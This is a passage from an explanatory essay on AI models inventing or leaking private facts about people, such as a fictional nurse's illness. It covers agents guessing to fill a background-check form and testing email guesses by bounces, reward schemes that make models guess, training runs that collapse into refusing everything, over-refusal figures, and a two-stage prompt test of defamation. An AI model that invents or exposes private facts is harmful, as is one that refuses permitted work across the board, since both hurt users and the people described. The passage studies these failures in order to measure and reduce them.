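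Fiction raises a different problem because nobody expects it to be accurate. OpenAI lets a model make up official statistics for a satirical article, reasoning that readers can't reasonably expect them to be true. This resolves the concern about honesty but not the one about privacy. If a user asks for a realistic story in which Dana, a nurse in Leeds, hides her bipolar disorder from her colleagues, someone could copy a paragraph into a message with nothing to show that it was fiction. The English couple in *P v Quigley* stopped the publication of invented sexual scenes about them even though the novella thinly disguised them. A model could offer, "I'll write this about an invented nurse in another city and keep the secrecy and the night shifts." A sketch in which a prime minister is allergic to voters needs no such change, because it is about public conduct and nobody would mistake an extract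 for a real diagnosis.

These problems are more serious with agents, which are models that use tools such as web search to carry out tasks in many steps. Suppose the employer tells an agent to compile background checks on five finalists and gives it a form with a box marked "health". The empty box works like a loaded question, even though no one has asked about Dana, and the agent may fill it in from her posts, from another Dana's posts, or by making something up. The result goes into a file that other people and programs may later treat as an established record.

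An agent can also turn guesses into real information by testing them. In one violation that OpenAI describes, a model takes employees' names from professional sites, generates likely email addresses and sends messages to see which ones bounce. The model invents each address, but those that don't bounce are probably real. An agent that guessed at Dana's illness and then looked for a matching patient group would be testing its guess in the same way.

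A good report on Dana might read: "Nursing registration: confirmed on the public register. Employment: two of three listed posts confirmed on employers' websites, nothing found about the third. Health, family life and personal finances: outside the scope of this check for all candidates." "Nothing found" is useful for the third post because the employer is entitled to check it. It would be harmful for health, because if four candidates' reports said "nothing found", any other entry for the fifth would be revealing. The agent also shouldn't search for information about health, family life or personal finances.

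### What refusing too much costs

In the example of the 1,000 people, refusing 95% of the time for everyone would raise the number of refusals from 275 to 950. All 675 extra refusals would concern people without a record. The model had nothing to tell the employer about these people and might have invented something if it had tried to answer. For questions about private people's health, refusing uniformly therefore withholds very little useful information. That loss grows quickly once developers extend the rule to people with public power or to subjects on which good sources exist.

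Journalists would be the first to notice a problem with OpenAI's condition that information about public figures must be unlikely to cause harm. Read literally, it would stop a model from repeating even a well-sourced newspaper report that a minister had secretly borrowed money from a company he regulates, because the report obviously harms him. Yet such a debt is a matter of public concern. A better test would be whether the matter bears on his public role and whether a reliable source has published it. If both are true, the model should name the source and include the minister's response.

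The Model Spec has no exception for requests with a good cause, but it lets a model translate, summarise or reformat material that the user supplies, even if it is sensitive. In one example, a model may extract names and phone numbers from an uploaded alumni directory. A reporter who has obtained the minister's loan agreement could therefore ask for a summary, but the model shouldn't fill in the missing pages. This division of labour seems reasonable, since the reporter remains responsible for how they obtained the document and for checking it.

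Refusals can also make it harder for people to get false claims about themselves corrected. Holmen and Martin Bernklau discovered the false stories by asking chatbots about themselves. If a chatbot refuses such questions but still produces the falsehood when the question is worded differently, the victim loses the easiest way of finding out. Most participants in the LMP2 audit wanted models to erase or correct data about them, which is difficult if they can't see what the models produce. A developer could offer a separate service that verifies users' identities and shows them how the model answers a range of questions about their name. But users would then have to give more personal data to the company they were complaining about.

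Some refusals would leave a falsehood uncorrected. For example, a chatbot that avoided any sentence connecting Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, with bribery couldn't tell users that he was the whistleblower. OpenAI also counts some refusals as violations, such as withholding the contact details of estate agents who advertise for business because the model wrongly treats them as private individuals.

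Overly crude rules may also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that doesn't serve the user, could come to care more about protecting itself than about helping people. Similarly, a model that learned to refuse whenever a name and an illness appeared together might turn away a man who asks how to support his sister through a bipolar episode. He supplied the diagnosis himself, so refusing would hide nothing from him and would leave his sister worse off.

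## Training and testing models not to invent private facts

A developer can publish a rule that its model should decline questions about private people's health and admit when it doesn't know the answer to other questions. The model will follow the rule only as far as training has made such responses likely, and much ordinary training rewards guessing instead. If a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than declining.

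### Making a wrong guess expensive

The OpenAI researchers who proved the lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts also proposed a scoring rule that removes this incentive. Each question states a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining earns 0. If q is the probability that the model's answer is right, then answering has an expected score of

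q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if q is greater than t.

With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6.0 points, compared with +0.3 under plain accuracy scoring. In case C, where the model has no information about Dana, naming bipolar disorder has an expected score of −8.9 points if 1% of people have the illness.

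This rule penalises errors but not disclosures of private facts. In case A, where the model has memorised Dana's real diagnosis, it earns the full point for naming it. The rule also rewards denials. If the employer asks whether Dana has bipolar disorder, "no" has a 99% chance of being right even when the model has no information about her, so its expected score is +0.9. A model trained this way would learn to deny illnesses confidently, and employers could treat a missing denial as a yes. Threshold scoring therefore suits questions about public matters but not private ones, which need a different reward.

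### Results of training on such scores

Developers usually train on scores like these with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering was expected to score better than declining only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. On four sets of factual questions, without access to documents, Llama 3.1 8B's share of wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its share of right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. When they scored declining as harshly as a wrong answer, the share of wrong answers rose to 63.3%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate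 rewards for declining cut wrong answers considerably, with little loss of performance in larger models.

A threshold of 0.5 is too low for many claims about people, because a model that was 60% confident that a man had a criminal record would still state it. Ideally, one model would follow whatever threshold was specified in the question. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train such a model by randomly varying the threshold, t, but failed. The model declined about equally often at every threshold, and declined too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

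He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a detail of the training method. The usual software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model declines once and answers wrongly three times. With a penalty of 1, the scores are 0, −1, −1 and −1, which become +1.73 for the refusal and −0.58 for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, the results are the same. In any group with only two distinct scores, the division makes a low threshold and a high one produce the same results, and most groups in their experiments had one or two distinct scores.

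He and colleagues left out the division and shrank the scores at high thresholds so that very large penalties wouldn't destabilise the training. As the threshold t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their small model went from declining about 19% of questions to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% required at the highest threshold.

The results were much worse on SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts. A larger model's accuracy fell short of the threshold by an average of 36.8 percentage points, compared with 37.2 for a model trained only to answer correctly. It gave fewer wrong answers because it declined more often, but the answers it gave were no more reliable. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions mostly come from missing knowledge, so the model has little basis for telling right answers from wrong ones. Questions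 about private people are probably closer to this test than to the mathematics problems on which the method worked well.

Wu and colleagues had more success when they had the model output a confidence, p, with every answer and used separate software to decide whether to show the answer. Their reward was 2pv − p², where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.09 for a confidence of 0.3 and −0.27 for a confidence of 0.9. The average reward is highest when the confidence matches the chance of being right. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics, and its confidence on SimpleQA was about as well calibrated as that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it got far fewer answers right. For private matters, the software would have to withhold the confidence as well as the answer, since even a calibrated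 estimate can expose someone.

### When a model declines everything

Error penalties can also lead a model to refuse every question, including ones it could answer, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

In Che and colleagues' analysis, the model answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), and training moves v up or down. Each push is proportional to σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Developers normally add a second force that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, expecting it to prevent this kind of drift. Che and colleagues prove that this pull shrinks by the same factor, so once the model rarely answers, almost nothing pushes it to start again.

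A model can begin to slide towards declining every question when answering them all would lose points on average. At t = 0.9, this is true of any set of questions the model gets right less than 90% of the time. For example, suppose the model has a 98% chance of being right on half the questions and a 2% chance on the rest. Answering everything earns −4 points per question on average, and declining everything earns 0. The best policy is to answer only the easy half, which earns +0.4, but the model may never reach it. The average score still rises towards zero as the model declines more questions, which looks like improvement to the developer.

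Che and colleagues found that within ten training steps, a model of 1.5 billion weights stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a larger model eventually recovered. Their proof doesn't fully cover ordinary language models, which use the same weights to decide whether to answer and what to write. Wei and colleagues' model also kept answering about half the questions, so the collapse isn't inevitable. But *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" with the same scores of 1, 0 and −1. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, and in those groups refusing always scores higher than answering.

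Che and colleagues also found that dividing by the standard deviation can undo the intended threshold. When answers become so rare that a group contains at most one, every penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1. A developer who wanted the model to answer only above 90% confidence would then be training it to answer above 50%. Che and colleagues recommend training the model to always answer and report its confidence, much as Wu and colleagues do, and applying the threshold only when people use the model.

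### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar names

A more direct method is to train the model on examples of good refusals. In the version Wei and colleagues tested for comparison, called R-Tuning, developers ask the model each training question 256 times. If it never answers correctly, they replace the correct answer with "I don't know" and train the model on that. This cut the wrong answers of Qwen2.5 7B, an Alibaba model, from 61.4% to 11.3%, but correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%. Reinforcement learning produced a similar share of wrong answers, 12.9%, but more correct ones, 18.6%.

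Developers can add training questions about invented names, for which "I don't know" is always a safe answer. These questions are easy to write, but a model may learn only to spot names that look invented. Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models from Swiss public institutions, illustrates the problem. According to *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the smaller model declined 87.1% of questions about fabricated entities, up from 27.0% for its predecessor. But on short factual questions about real entities, it hallucinated 71.5% of the time, almost the same as before, and the larger model's rate rose from 54.0% to 59.6%. The training examples therefore need to include questions that no available text answers about real people with half-familiar names, such as town councillors and people who have written a few articles.

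Magnussen and Böhme suggest penalising wrong answers about people more heavily than other errors, or training a model to refuse questions about people who aren't famous. The second suggestion is too broad, since a patient may reasonably ask whether a little-known surgeon is on the medical register. It would be better to base the refusal on the subject of the question. A developer could use rewards like these, where the exact numbers matter less than their order:

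| Subject of the question | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Standard privacy refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public matter | +1 | −9 | 0 | −1 |
| A private person's health, sex life or finances | −9 | −9 | −1 | +1 |

In the second row, right and wrong answers get the same score, so the grader doesn't need to find out whether Dana is ill. Developers can therefore train this behaviour on thousands of names without collecting anyone's medical history. The scoring also teaches the model to refuse in the same words whether or not it has a record.

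The main risk is over-refusal, so the training set also needs similar questions that the model should answer, such as a request for advice on supporting a sick relative. On a test of harmless requests that sound risky, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after its first stage of fine-tuning to 81.5% after the last. Xu and colleagues caution that some of the requests do deserve a refusal, so the increase is more informative than the final figure.

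### Search results and people who share a name

Web search usually reduces errors, but documents alone don't stop a model from guessing. When Wei and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B retrieved documents without further training, right answers rose from 32.1% to 37.7%. Wrong answers also rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because the model declined less often. With both the documents and the researchers' training, 44.4% of answers were right and 18.8% were wrong.

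Search can also return pages about other people with the same name. Magnussen and Böhme describe a model whose output had a Senator Grundy serving from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. It had merged Joseph Grundy with Felix Grundy, who lived a century earlier. The dates make that mistake obvious, but nothing would look odd if a model combined one Dana's job with another Dana's bankruptcy. If 20 people in the country have the same full name, a page that gives no other details has only a 5% chance of being about the right one. A model should look for a second identifier, such as a workplace or a city, before it uses a page about somebody with a common name.

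*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search the web by rewarding them for declining to answer, with a smaller reward the more likely the model is to be right. It also adjusts this reward during training so that the models don't end up always refusing. Training like this could teach a model to decline when its search finds nothing useful. It won't prevent a well-sourced answer about a different person with the same name unless the graders check whom each page describes.

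### Blocking a name

Name filters, such as the one OpenAI used after Alexander Hanff's request, are appealing because they need no retraining. But they don't help people who haven't complained, and most people never find out what a chatbot has written about them.

Name blocks also hide true and useful information. After the journalist Martin Bernklau complained that Copilot falsely called him a criminal, Microsoft blocked the chatbot from using his name at all. Magnussen and Böhme point out that readers and possible employers may then fail to find a journalist's work.

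A filter could instead look for any answer that attributes an illness, a debt or a sexual history to a private person. This would protect people who have never complained, but it is much harder to build. Software can recognise a phone number, for instance, but can't easily distinguish a personal number from a business one. Even a filter with a low error rate could block more harmless answers than harmful ones. Suppose 1,000 of every million answers make such a claim, and the filter catches 95% of them but wrongly blocks 1% of the other answers. It would stop 950 harmful answers and 9,990 harmless ones. A topic filter is therefore more useful as a backup for a well-trained model than as a replacement for training.

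### Removing what the model has stored

Machine unlearning is a range of techniques for reducing the influence of particular training data on a model without retraining it from scratch. Model editing is a narrower technique that changes some of a model's weights to change its answer about one subject. Both can help when a model has memorised something. In case E, a developer could look for the clinic's mistaken list in the training data and try to make the model unlearn it. Finding every copy can be difficult, and unlearning still takes a lot of computation, though less than retraining. Bellemans and colleagues add that developers generally can't selectively remove data that a model has absorbed into its weights.

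In case C, there is no item to unlearn, and removing the general patterns behind the guess would damage the model's ability to discuss medicine. Editing also requires a replacement, and changing "Dana has bipolar disorder" to "Dana is healthy" would make the model state another private claim about her, which might be false.

Unlearning could make invention more likely. In the experiments on familiar names, a model that recognised a name but lacked the relevant facts was more likely to guess. If unlearning removed a councillor's real medical history but left her name familiar, the model might invent an illness for her. Nobody seems to have tested this on private facts, but a developer could do so by checking whether the model makes new claims after unlearning, as well as whether it still repeats the removed fact.

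### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one training example. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single example. Training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

P(D produces a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(D′ produces a model in S) + δ.

Here δ is a very small number, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. One example can multiply the probability of a given result by at most about 7.4 when ε = 2, and by almost 3,000 when ε = 8. Developers usually provide this protection by limiting how much each example can change the weights and adding random noise.

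A model trained this way should be unable to recite Dana's entry from a leaked list that appeared only once. But Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that such models tend to make up more.

Researchers trained GPT-J, an older open model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended, asked it to write articles on the same topics, and used software to check each claim. On AI topics, 37.7% of the claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before this training, so the training didn't help at ε = 8, the stricter setting. These differences are small, and the one for ε = 16 wasn't statistically significant. Human reviewers, who compared only ordinary training and ε = 16, also found more unsupported claims with differential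 privacy.

The gap was larger in VaultGemma, a small Google model pretrained entirely with differential privacy (ε = 2). On science topics, 39.5% of its claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar model without this protection. The 2019 model GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although it was not trained on the articles.

Ramesh and colleagues attribute the effect to the noise weakening the link between a subject and the correct next word, which spreads the probability over many other words, some of them plausible but wrong. In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on made-up facts about fictional capitals. With ordinary training, it could learn a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 13 or lower, it learned none, even when a fact appeared 900 times in total.

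Differential privacy can therefore turn case A into case C, where the model no longer reveals Dana's real diagnosis but may invent one. Its protection against leaks is also incomplete. Ramesh and colleagues applied it to passages of 512 tokens, so a diagnosis that appeared in 40 separate posts would get much weaker protection than one that appeared once. Nor does it stop a model from inferring an illness from posts it finds through web search, as in case B. Ramesh and colleagues didn't test differential privacy together with training to decline, but they think such training could reduce the extra hallucination without eliminating it. For private facts, the combination looks much better than differential privacy alone, since a model that refuses all questions about Dana's health won't invent answers to them.

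### What a sound test would measure

Existing hallucination tests mostly ask about public facts. A test of invented private facts would need both real volunteers and fictional people. The volunteers, including many with half-familiar names, would agree to questions about their health, relationships and money. They could mark the answers on their own devices and send the researchers only the totals, so nobody has to compile a list of diagnoses. Any specific illness a model attributes to a fictional person is invented, but fictional people can't replace the volunteers, because models may decline to answer more readily when a name is fictional.

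The questions should include neutral questions, questions that presuppose an illness, and background-check forms with an empty health box. Researchers should repeat each question, add follow-ups, and run every test with and without web search. Magnussen and Böhme recommend separating errors the model introduces from errors already in the documents it reads. Their classification also distinguishes, for example, a made-up fact from a mix-up of two people, which is useful because a mix-up may require better search, while a made-up illness requires better refusals.

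The results need at least three separate scores:

- The invention rate is how often the model makes a specific private claim that no record or other information about the person supports. Hedged claims such as "she probably has bipolar disorder" should count.
- The disclosure rate is how often it reveals a real record. Researchers can measure this safely by placing a fictional clinic list, with an invented patient, among the search results.
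- The over-refusal rate is how often it declines a question it should answer, such as one about a politician's published statement or the user's own illness.

A model can have a low hallucination rate and still be useless. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that subtracts points for wrong answers, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* at one point listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. The models with the best overall scores are far larger. Artificial Analysis later ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 points and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48. Similarly, a useless model that refused every question containing a name would get perfect scores for neither inventing nor disclosing private facts.

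Researchers should also compare how often a model refuses for people with and without a planted record, since a difference would let employers guess who has one. They also need many questions, because a model that invents nothing in 300 independent trials could still have a true invention rate as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 trials with no inventions. Asking the same question about the same person 20 times doesn't count as 20 independent trials.

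### The Apertus test

The team behind Apertus 1.5 ran a test of this general kind, which Xu and colleagues call private person defamation, before releasing the models. In the scenario, a user looks up a real private individual and gets damaging information that is partly incorrect. The testers used a two-stage prompt to see whether the model would treat a lawsuit that never happened as real. They also checked whether it would write a biography that combined false claims about the person's life with enough correct details to identify them. They tested by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian in Cyrillic script, which they included because it has relatively little training data.

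The results varied a lot between languages and names. The model refused to write about the person in the vast majority of cases, and its other answers carried disclaimers or couldn't reasonably be linked to a real person. It rejected the invented lawsuit almost every time, except in Serbian. The team judged the models better at this than other widely used open models and did not block the release.

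The Serbian result matters because a false claim can damage a person's reputation whatever language the user writes in. The models were also weaker in Serbian in a separate test on harmful health advice, where they consistently warned users in the other languages. Training to refuse in English and a few other large languages evidently doesn't fully carry over. An average would hide this, because a model that accepted a false lawsuit 40% of the time in one language and never in four others would have an overall rate of only 8%.

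The published account doesn't include the number of names the testers tried or how often the Serbian answers were wrong. The smaller model also refused many harmless requests, so it may have been refusing a great deal in general rather than protecting private people in particular. The testers asked about lawsuits, which are usually public, and not about illnesses, debts or sexual histories, where an invention would be closest to a privacy violation.

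As of early December 2026, no other test from this year appears to systematically measure how often models invent sensitive claims about private people. The LMP2 audit included medical conditions, but only nine participants chose them. Magnussen and Böhme have called for a dedicated benchmark for false personal data and plan to build one.
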